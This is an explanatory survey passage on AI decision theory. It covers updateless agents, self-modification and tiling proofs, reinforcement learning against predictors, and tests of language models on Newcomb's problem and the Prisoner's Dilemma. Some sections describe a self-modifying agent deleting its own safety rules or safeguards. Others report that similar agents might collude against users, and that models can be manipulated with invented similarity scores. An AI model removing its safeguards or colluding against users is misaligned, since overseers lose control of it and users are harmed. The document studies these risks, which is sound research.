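Another reader argued that the original agent makes no mistake. On this view, if people care equally about both worlds whichever values they have, the AI has no reason to find out which world it is in, and it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski agrees if the 50–50 split is the best description of what people want. But if the split expresses uncertainty about their true values, Demski argues that Geometric UDT is known to be better by those values, whatever they are.

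That is correct only in comparison with the updateful fallback. If people really value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 and the fallback is worth 100. If they value puppies, always making rainbows is worth 0 and the fallback is worth 90. Neither policy is better in both cases, but always making rainbows has the higher average, so the reader is right under the stated assumptions. With Geometric UDT, a designer gives up 5 units of expected utility to rule out an AI that knows what people value and provides none of it. That trade-off seems reasonable for developers who doubt that their prior is accurate, or that people care about other worlds as much as the example assumes.

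### Soto's trade-off

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) responds to the hope that very capable AI systems will avoid bargaining failures simply by being updateless. Soto argues that every piece of information presents a trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on the information can respond better to its situation, but other agents may exploit that dependence. Commitment races arise from the same trade-off.

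Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the difficulty is that the earlier self must decide, using only its prior, which information the agent's actions will depend on. Agents with different priors will decide this differently. The agent cannot avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

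Greater intelligence may not help agents coordinate. Soto compares this to Go, where a program that improves becomes more likely to beat a human but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a larger share. Soto allows that most thinking may be safe in practice and that agents with suitable priors may coordinate well, but argues that updatelessness alone does not guarantee coordination.

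### Partly updateless designs

Many designs fall between updating on everything and updating on nothing. Several commenters favour an agent that updates on the results of calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It stops paying in the weekly mugging as soon as it has calculated the digit, but it still pays if the predictor uses a coin. The design fails in Agent Simulates Predictor, because once the agent has calculated the predictor's forecast, it treats that forecast as fixed. Soto adds that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp, and that other agents might still exploit an agent that updates on one of them.

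Another approach is the two-stage method from the previous section, in which the agent thinks briefly before choosing how to act. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski works this out for a logical inductor, running it briefly and using its prices to choose a policy. The policy then decides how to use the results of a much longer run. Suppose the agent has a billion steps of computing time and uses the first thousand to choose its policy. It performs as follows:

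- **Counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi.** It pays if calculating the digit takes more than a thousand steps.
- **Agent Simulates Predictor.** It takes one box if the predictor has time to repeat those thousand steps and so foresee the policy.
- **XOR blackmail.** It refuses to pay.
- **Troll Bridge.** It probably fails, because the short stage grows along with the agent's computing time and eventually finds the harmful proof.

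These are long-run results, and they assume that the short stage already has sensible beliefs. Because that stage keeps growing, the agent also learns slowly. In the weekly mugging, it would pay until the short stage could calculate the digit and then stop.

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it works only if the designer chooses the length of the short stage well, and there is no principle for choosing it. A commenter observed that if an agent is too updateless, it may give influence over its actions to beings that nobody believes exist, while if it is too updateful, it may miss opportunities to cooperate.

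A designer could reduce the risk by treating all-upside and mixed-upside cases separately. *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests one mechanism that reliably handles all-upside cases, such as Agent Simulates Predictor, and another with weaker guarantees for mixed-upside cases, such as counterfactual mugging. Demski has not found a natural way to build the first mechanism with logical induction.

### What Dai still finds puzzling

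Wei Dai now doubts that UDT is on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai lists seven problems and considers most of them wide open. Earlier sections covered several of them: how to define logical counterfactuals, how to make an agent updateless about logic, how to avoid commitment races, and why game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents. Dai also asks how people could use UDT, since it assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people cannot do.

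Mixed populations pose another problem. Suppose 90% of agents use UDT and 10% use CDT, nobody can tell which is which, and random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once with the payoffs used earlier. If the UDT agents cooperate, they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is better than the 1 each would get if they all defected. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so they have no obvious reason to switch to UDT. A small minority of UDT agents would have no such advantage in a population that mostly used CDT, because they would defect too and everyone would get 1.

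Dai's remaining two puzzles concern what belongs in the prior and what belongs in the agent's values. Suppose a fair coin toss produces one copy of an agent on heads and two on tails. Each copy can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy should assign tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3. An updateless agent doesn't need to answer, because it chooses one policy for all the copies. If it cares about their total winnings, it will pay up to 67 cents for each ticket, and if it cares about their average winnings, it will pay up to 50 cents. This turns an apparent disagreement about probability into a difference in preferences. Dai asks whether that is correct and where such preferences would come from.

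UDT also assumes that an agent's utility depends on how the whole world turns out, not on which part of the world the agent occupies. Many people care about themselves in particular. If such a person were copied, each copy would favour itself over the other, although before the copying the person might have wanted both copies to share equally. Dai has no solution for agents with such values.

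## Checking whether the agent would keep its own procedure

Under Demski's Eventual Learning rule, an agent in week 50 of the endless mugging can foresee that it will stop paying around week 100. By the prior it uses in week 50, each later refusal costs it $4,950 on average. If it could edit its own code, it would therefore delete the rule that makes it stop. A designer who had added the rule to protect against a bad prior would then lose that protection.

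An agent that can rewrite itself may replace its decision procedure, because it judges that procedure by the procedure's own standard and may rate another one higher. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) argues that designers should care about this even if they never plan to let a system modify itself. If the system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect working against it and must keep denying it that chance. Demski and colleagues also point out that designers can't check a safeguard in isolation, because any argument that the agent will keep one property relies on other properties that it must also keep.

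### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

Soares and Fallenstein follow a CDT agent through four steps:

1. The agent may rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy may rewrite itself.
4. The copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before.

At step 1 there is no copy yet, so the agent's choice of code causes both players' actions. The agent will earn 1 if its code defects and 2 if its code cooperates. It therefore rewrites itself to cooperate, and would give up as much as one unit of utility to be able to do so.

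If the agent has no such opportunity until step 3, it treats the other copy's choice as fixed. Defecting then yields one unit more whatever that choice is, so the agent would give up as much as one unit to avoid the same change. It has the same goals as before, but it now traces the effects of its choice from a later point in time.

A CDT agent that rewrites itself at time *t* becomes an agent that always does what would have been best, judging by causal effects from time *t* onwards. If it rewrites itself on a Monday and a Newcomb predictor with 99% accuracy examines it on Tuesday, it takes one box and averages $990,000, but if the predictor examined it on Sunday, it takes both boxes and averages $11,000. EDT agents are unstable too, since one that expects evidential blackmail would rewrite itself to refuse, which saves it $99.6 million on average.

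### Retro blackmail

Predictions from old information are a realistic worry for software, because developers keep earlier versions and thieves can copy them. Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail problem uses the same virus and dollar amounts as counterfactual blackmail (a $100 million ransom to prevent $150 million in damage), but the researcher has the agent's original code. After the researcher gets the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can install a patch that makes it refuse to pay. The researcher knows this, and so also predicts whether an agent with the original code would install the patch.

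| | Researcher expects payment and releases the virus | Researcher expects refusal and does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does not install the patch | Loses $100m | Loses nothing |
| Agent installs the patch | Loses $150m | Loses nothing |

A CDT agent takes the column as given, because its present choice has no causal influence on a forecast made from its old code. The patch costs it $50 million in the first column and makes no difference in the second. If the agent assigns probability *q* to the first column, it would pay up to $50 million × *q* to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein note that *q* can consistently be 1, in which case the agent would pay $49 million and lose $149 million in total, including the ransom.

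If the forecast is accurate, only the top left and bottom right cells can occur. The old code that the researcher analyses makes the same choice about the patch as the agent does, so an agent that installs the patch never sees the virus. A CDT agent has no causal reason to start taking this logical connection into account.

The agent that CDT turns into would not change its procedure any further, yet it pays the blackmailer. Reflective stability is therefore a weak test on its own. It shows that a procedure rates well by its own standard, which is also true of some bad procedures. The case is also a reason not to build a rough procedure and rely on the agent to improve it, because the agent will give up resources to keep some of the faults.

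### Agents that must prove their successors safe

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied self-modification in agents that take an action only if they can prove, in a formal system S, that it achieves their goal. Such an agent also needs this proof before it builds a successor or rewrites itself into one. A design "tiles" if agents of that design approve successors of the same design.

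Suppose the successor will also use S and follow the same rule. The agent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if S proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. So whatever the successor does, S will have proved that it achieves the goal.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

To get from step 2 to step 3, the agent must prove "if S proves this, it is true" for statements that it has not proved itself. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove this only for the statements it proves anyway. The resulting problem, called the Löbian obstacle, is that the agent could approve its successor only by finding in advance every proof the successor might act on, which leaves little reason to build a successor.

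One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system. Let S₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let S₁ be S₀ with extra axioms stating that whatever S₀ proves is true, let S₂ do the same for S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₁₀ can approve a successor that uses S₉, but after ten generations the sequence of successors reaches S₀ and ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found more technical constructions in which the sequence never ends, so the obstacle does not make self-approval impossible. They considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

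Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that basic tiling works if the agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. The agent then stops at step 2 of the list above, which Löb's theorem does not block. A designer who trusts S can take step 3 on the agent's behalf, but the agent acts on a weaker standard than the one it started with.

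### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This suggests that expected utility maximisers might trust themselves more easily, but they first need a way to represent themselves. *Seeking Collaborators* describes one solution, the reflective oracles of Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein. These are imaginary devices that let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself.

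An agent with such a device could look up everything its successor will do, so it could easily trust the successor, but this setup is unrealistic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked for results that also cover agents that can't predict their successors in detail, a requirement called the Vingean principle. Such an agent has to base its trust on how the successor chooses. In a grant proposal, Demski compares this to trusting a chess program to win when you can't predict its moves.

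In *Understanding Trust*, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance. A self-modifying action forces the agent to respond to certain observations in certain ways. Each such action has a harmless imitation that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits.

A policy's "effective policy" describes the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. It replaces each self-modifying action with a pretence of that action and includes the responses that the modification would have forced. For example, suppose a robot's policy is to rewire itself in the morning so that it presses red in the evening, although the policy lists "press green" for the evening. The effective policy is to pretend to rewire in the morning and press red in the evening.

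### The theorem for UDT 1.1

The theorem states that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. It needs one assumption, policy fairness, which is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy that includes self-modification.
2. Its effective policy includes none, so that policy is its own effective policy.
3. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy and, by policy fairness, the same expected utility.
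4. So no self-modifying policy is better than every policy without self-modification.

Most of the conclusion follows from assuming policy fairness. Under that assumption, an agent can benefit from rewriting its code only through changes in its behaviour, and UDT 1.1 already compares every possible way of behaving. Some assumption of this kind is needed, because an environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves. But ordinary situations can violate policy fairness. For example, if a rewrite makes the agent's code run faster, pretending to make the rewrite will not save the same time.

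The theorem also allows ties. A self-modifying policy and its imitation have the same value, so a designer who wants the agent to leave its code alone has to add a tie-breaking rule. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep a safeguard that conflicts with its goals, either. If the safeguard blocks a response that is better according to the prior, the agent is no longer following the best policy and would gain by removing the safeguard.

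Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for a different reason. UDT 1.1 chooses all of its responses in one calculation, so the agent makes no separate later decision for it to trust.

### The theorems for UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so it has to rely on its later decisions, and it sometimes has good reason not to trust them. In the problem with the red and green buttons, suppose the agent assigns a 20% probability to pressing green on the other occasion. The agent then values pressing green at $2 and pressing red at $4. Pressing green now and also rewiring itself to press green next time would be worth $10, so it would do that if it could.

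The first theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes policy coordination, which excludes such cases. Under this assumption, if a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's actual policy, each of its responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers that response alone. The button example violates the assumption because always pressing green is the better policy, but each green press looks worse on its own.

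The proof assumes policy coordination and policy fairness. Fairness implies that the agent's actual policy and its effective version are equally good. Coordination then implies that each response in the effective version looks at least as good as the actual response, and none of the effective responses is a self-modification. Demski and colleagues criticize their own theorem because the agent trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it considers its decisions good.

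Their other main theorem makes the agent reason about its own procedure. It covers only self-modifications that change a single response and do not trigger further ones. Suppose an agent chooses between working and resting today, and between left and right tomorrow, with these utilities:

| | Left tomorrow | Right tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Work today | 6 | 8 |
| Rest today | 3 | 5 |

The agent can also rewire itself today in a way that looks like working and forces it to choose right tomorrow. In this example, the proof that it has no reason to do so runs as follows:

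1. Rewiring is worth 8, the same as working today and choosing right tomorrow anyway. This is a version of fairness for single actions.
2. If the agent just works today, it will choose tomorrow by UDT 1.0. It knows this rule but does not have to know which action the rule will select.
3. The action that UDT 1.0 selects tomorrow also belongs to the best pair of actions. This is a weaker coordination assumption.
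4. Working today and taking that action tomorrow, whatever it turns out to be, is worth at least 8, the value of the best pair. This assumption is called faith in joint argmax.
5. So working is worth at least as much as rewiring.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption of faith in joint argmax. Suppose the agent is only 70% confident that tomorrow's calculation will choose correctly. Working today is then worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4, and the agent prefers to rewire. The assumption rules out this kind of doubt. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

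The assumption also sets no upper limit on the agent's confidence in its later choices, so an agent that overrates them satisfies the assumption just as well as one that judges them correctly. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which an agent is content with its procedure, but those conditions don't guarantee that it should be.

The proof also requires the agent to have orderly expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues hope to meet this requirement with a form of logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs make a poor prior. So they would like the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous.

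One example is a counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the predictor first tosses it several times as a demonstration. In one version, the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the demonstration it actually saw, so the best policy is to estimate the bias from those tosses and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In the other version, the predictor averages over every demonstration the agent might have seen, and the best policy is to pay regardless of how the tosses land. An agent with limited computing power should treat its own calculations like those tosses, but it is not yet clear what would count as an observation in that case.

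### Work since the first paper

Demski's second paper, *Communication & Trust* (September 2025), relaxes the first paper's assumption that self-modifying actions form a separate class and always work. The agent now assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, since a program can damage itself by accident while doing something else.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes from 2026, tries to remove the need for logical omniscience, or knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. The notes let the agent undervalue its later choice by some amount ε. This error doesn't grow in the rest of the proof, so the agent values a self-modification at most ε more than keeping its procedure. In the example above, ε is 0.6. The notes then consider a boundedly rational inductive agent, which keeps testing hypotheses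 that promise high rewards. As this agent learns over a long series of rounds, its average error tends to zero.

A low average error offers little protection against an act the agent needs to perform only once. If the error were 0.6 in 1,000 of a million rounds and zero in the rest, the average would be 0.0006, but the agent could rewrite itself in any of those 1,000 rounds. The result is more reassuring about small, reversible changes than about the permanent removal of a safeguard.

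The main version of the result also assumes that the agent's response to one observation is no evidence about its response to another. This is a lot to assume about a single program, whose responses all come from the same code. The notes offer two replacements:

- **A condition the agent can check.** Its actual choice today must be the best one to combine with any choice tomorrow. Working meets this condition in the table above, because it beats resting in both columns. But an agent that keeps to situations of this kind may miss the best outcome available.
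- **A commitment to explore.** The agent tries every combination of responses again and again, but ever more rarely. This removes the assumptions about how payoffs are arranged, but it is no use to an agent that acts only once. It also requires the agent to keep trying bad combinations, which may be dangerous.

Both replacements still cover only changes to a single response. The notes leave open what happens if the successor forms its beliefs separately, since the agent would then have to evaluate choices based on different probabilities.

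Demski has given decision theory a lower priority. *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, describes a project on trust between agents that update in the ordinary way. The project represents human scientific and philosophical progress with one logical inductor and progress in AI with another, and the aim is to work out when one should trust the other.

### How updateless and proof-based designs compare

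Updateless agents have the better results on this test. They already act as they would have wanted to commit to acting. If they also take account of logical connections, they refuse retro blackmail without a patch. Their theorems depend on strong assumptions, but Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

A proof-based agent can share some of these advantages. If it selects a complete policy by proof, it has no later proofs to trust, and much the same argument applies to it as to UDT 1.1. The Löbian obstacle arises when the agent will keep searching for proofs after each observation and must decide now whether to rely on them. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports having lost interest in the proof-based approach to tiling. Demski would rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties and will keep them than require a safety proof for every action.

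The agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied have one advantage over Slepnev's. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, explains that they avoid the five-and-ten problem because they need a proof only about the action they take. Suppose such an agent's goal is a utility of at least 7. It cannot take the $5 bill because of a proof that doing so yields at least 7, since taking the bill would make that conclusion false, and a sound system cannot prove a false conclusion. However, somebody has to set the target, and with a target of 4 the agent might settle for the $5.

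Fallenstein also considers an agent that abandons its fallback action only if it can prove that another action gives more. This agent is again vulnerable to spurious proofs. If its fallback is the $10 bill, it may find a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields only 1, and so take the $5. An agent that can rewrite itself has the same weakness if it follows the seemingly natural safety rule "Keep the present code unless a replacement is provably better". It could find a spurious proof that keeping its code leads to a bad result, and replace the code for that reason.

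## What trained AI systems do in these problems

Developers build today's leading AI agents by training a neural network to predict text, then training it further with rewards for good answers and completed tasks. They don't write a decision theory into it. The resulting system has no separate prior or utility function that a designer could set, and it doesn't search for proofs about its own code before acting. This raises the question of what comparing decision procedures is good for.

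One view is that the theory of decision procedures concerns a kind of agent nobody is building. This is most convincing for proof-based designs, since spurious proofs can mislead only an agent that acts on proofs about itself. The theorems about self-modification also assume an agent that maximises expected utility by a known rule. If developers dislike how a trained system treats its copies, they can try to train it to behave differently without settling which decision theory is right.

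The other answer is that the theories describe where training may lead and what to test for. Training may have made an agent likely to defect against its copy without anyone intending this. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a post from early 2026, quotes researchers who fear that AI companies might train systems towards CDT without realising it. Developers have begun to test for such tendencies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a decision theory evaluation as part of its alignment assessment. Some of the more exotic settings are also becoming practical. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use language models to read an opponent's code and write a response, as in program equilibrium.

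Proof search may well remain irrelevant to trained systems. The difference between EDT and CDT is harder to dismiss, because it affects behaviour that developers can measure. Developers still have to decide which behaviour they want. Cooperation between similar agents is useful when they negotiate for different users, but Kundu and colleagues warn that they may also collude against users.

### Reinforcement learning against a predictor

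In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that earned the most. The standard theory assumes that rewards depend on the agent's actions and the state of its surroundings. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when rewards also depend directly on the agent's policy, including how likely it is to take each action.

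In one example, a self-driving car in a trial chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and careful driving turns out to be better. If a company then deploys many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and start cutting them off. The trial correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but not the effect of a policy of always driving carefully.

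The same gap appears in their version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is worth 5, and the opaque box is worth 10 if full. The predictor knows the agent's probability of taking only the opaque box and fills that box with that probability.

| Probability of taking one box | Average reward for one box | Average reward for both | Average reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
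| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | **10** |

The best policy is to always take one box. But suppose an agent following this policy occasionally tries taking both. It gets 15 instead of 10, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, which lowers the average payoff of each choice, but taking both still averages 5 more than taking one. The agent ends up taking both boxes and getting 5.

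Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the reward for each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, but a learner that stops exploring early could still get stuck on it because it would not discover that taking both pays more.

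Earlier experiments seem to conflict with this. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that simple learners chose the action with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and contrasts this with causal decision theory. The results probably differ because the predictions depended on something different. Suppose the predictor forecasts each individual action and is right 90% of the time. With the same boxes, taking one earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6, so a learner that compares average rewards takes one.

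The same algorithm can therefore act like EDT when predictions track individual actions, and like CDT when they track only the agent's probabilities. Bell and colleagues consider the second case more realistic for AI, because a program can randomise its actions while others work out the probabilities from its code. Someone who tests a language model a thousand times similarly learns how often it gives each answer, but not which answer it will give next.

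Suppose two copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, following the same policy but randomising separately. Defecting earns one unit more than cooperating under any policy, so a value-based learner settles on defecting and gets 1, although always cooperating would earn 2.

Other problems have several ratifiable policies. In a coordination game like the red and green button game, a learner that always picks the worse option against a copy has no reason to switch, just as UDT 1.0 can get stuck on red.

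A learner may also never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death knows only the probability that the agent will go to each city. The agent gets 10 if it survives and nothing if it dies, so the best policy is to choose each city half the time, for an average of 5. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest, apart from rare exploration, cannot keep to this mixture. A learner that gives similarly rated actions similar probabilities can keep to it if it reduces its randomness slowly enough. However, Bell and colleagues constructed another problem in which that kind of learner also fails.

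These results cover value-based learners, but developers often train language models by adjusting action probabilities directly. Bell and colleagues leave such methods to later work. The simplest such method would also learn to take both boxes in the example above, because it raises the probability of any action that does better than the current average.

A designer could avoid the problem by comparing the rewards of whole policies, as UDT 1.1 does. In the example, this means comparing a reward of 10 for always taking one box with a reward of 5 for always taking both. Bell and colleagues mention work on learning to predict a policy's reward, but do not yet know how practical it is.

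The source of the rewards also matters. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency*, considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's action. The agent's behaviour then depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. For example, in Newcomb's problem, an overseer who uses CDT to score answers before anyone opens the boxes will reward taking both.

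### Learners that plan for the worst case

Another response is to build a learner that evaluates policies and makes weaker assumptions about its environment. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020.

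An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities. It calculates a policy's expected reward under each of these, takes the lowest figure as the policy's value, and chooses the policy with the highest value.

Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and plays the second machine. It keeps doing so even if the first pays better for a long time, because some unknown mechanism might change the odds as soon as the agent switches.

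When the agent updates on an observation that rules out some course of events, it records the reward it would have expected there and adds this to its later calculations. This keeps its choices consistent with its original plan, and resembles the way an updateless agent counts cases it knows are not real. The experiments do not test this on a problem like counterfactual mugging.

The Newcomb test uses a transparent box worth 1 and an opaque box worth 10 if full. If the predictor's accuracy is *r*, always taking one box earns 10*r* on average, and always taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − *r*). Taking one box is better when *r* is above 0.55. The agent switched from two boxes to one at this point and earned the best possible average over 1,000 episodes.

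This result is modest because the researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The agent had nothing to learn and no unknown hypotheses to guard against, so it only had to calculate the value of each policy. Aryal and colleagues say it outperforms CDT, which takes both boxes, but acknowledge that EDT also takes only one.

A second experiment tests the worst-case rule more directly. One arm of a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. Regret is how much less an agent can expect to earn than one that knows which world it is in.

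| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to a high regret of 39.6. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so this is equivalent to pulling that arm 99 times.

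The bad prior also has to be quite extreme. The regret figures imply that the trap subtracts 1,000 from the reward on about 1% of pulls, or 10 per pull on average. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave rewards more often would still avoid the trap if it assigned a risky world a probability above 4%. Planning for the worst case is therefore most useful when designers cannot trust the prior to give a risky world even that much probability. So far the method works only in very small problems where the agent's actions don't change its situation.

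### Asking language models about Newcomb's problem

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of Newcomb-like questions to put to language models. The capability questions have a correct answer and test whether a model can work out what follows in such a problem. The attitude questions call for a judgement that decision theorists dispute, such as whether to take one box.

*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that the models of that time were more likely to favour one box if they did well on the capability questions or on general tests. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend in 2026, with more capable models favouring EDT more.

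The dataset's current version, DTBench, has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right, according to Epoch AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right in August 2026. Lack of understanding is therefore no longer a good explanation for most of the best models' choices.

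Their attitudes are harder to interpret. Emery Cooper, who works on the benchmark, reviewed 17 answers in which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not fully agree with EDT, excluding questions with a known flaw. For 13 of them, EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all give the same answer, so the disagreement does not show that the model prefers one of these theories to another. One of the 13 questions resembles the smoking lesion problem. The model chose the equivalent of not smoking, while FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend smoking.

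The flawed questions can make a model seem to favor CDT more than it does. In one example from the discussion of *Opus 4.7 part 1 the model card*, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's code will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT. The model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who prefers EDT could also think that no warning is required.

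The post from early 2026 describes a less formal test of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box. The author then reduced the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both, Qwen3-Max declined to answer, and the other four still took one box.

With the smaller prize and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001 = $1,010.01. EDT and FDT therefore recommend taking both boxes, and would recommend taking one only if the predictor were right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Grok 4 made roughly this calculation and got the same figures, but Grok still took one box. Its answer may reflect a general preference for one-boxing more than a rule about expected utility. The test included only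 a few questions per model, some of them asked in accounts with saved preferences, so it can suggest such a preference but is less able to show how common it is.

### Whether similarity makes models cooperate

Kundu and colleagues tested language models' choices in games as well as their opinions. They asked nine models to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They collected ten answers for each setting.

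Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a similarity score, the models fell into different groups:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.
- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score.
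- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but went back to defecting at higher scores.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random, cooperating slightly more often as the score rose.

The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them cooperated out of self-interest. Another language model checked this reasoning for 17 possible justifications. The player's own payoff was important throughout, while concern for both players' total payoff was rare. As the similarity score rose, the models relied more often on the idea that similar players will reach the same conclusion, up to 96% of the time. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own even at a score of 100%, as CDT does.

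Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and then had to decide what it would do otherwise. If it would do the opposite, cooperating is better when the score is above 75%, with the payoffs used earlier. Kundu and colleagues propose instead that a similar player follows the other's change of plan with some probability and otherwise sticks to the original plan. Suppose both players plan to defect and one considers cooperating. If the other follows with probability *b*, cooperating is worth 2*b* and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 50%. The scores at which the six models switched are broadly compatible with either calculation.

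Other results fit neither calculation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the researchers told them only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated less when the researchers presented the same information in terms of difference instead of similarity. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players.

The researchers then told five of the models which test the score supposedly came from. The source made little difference, even when it was a series of random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised those scores as meaningless, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. An agent that used EDT correctly would ignore such a score, because matching coin tosses are no evidence that two players will make the same choice. Someone might therefore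 be able to manipulate these models by inventing a similarity score.

The final experiments used real scores. The researchers either measured how often two models gave the same answers on a test or had each model judge the other's answers and explanations. The models then played each other. The table shows their average payoff, where 1 means both always defected and 2 means both always cooperated.

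| Test used to measure similarity | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models' answers on the expert test differed so much that the models almost always defected when they saw the measured similarity score. When they judged each other's work, they rated themselves as much more similar and often cooperated. Real similarity scores can therefore support cooperation, but the result depends heavily on the method of measuring similarity.

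### What this reveals about the procedure inside

Answers and game choices show what a model tends to do in a given setting, but they are weaker evidence about how it decides. A model that takes one box may be applying EDT or FDT, or repeating a view common in its training data. The high capability scores make it harder to tell which, because a model that can work out what every theory recommends could follow any of them, or a different one each time.

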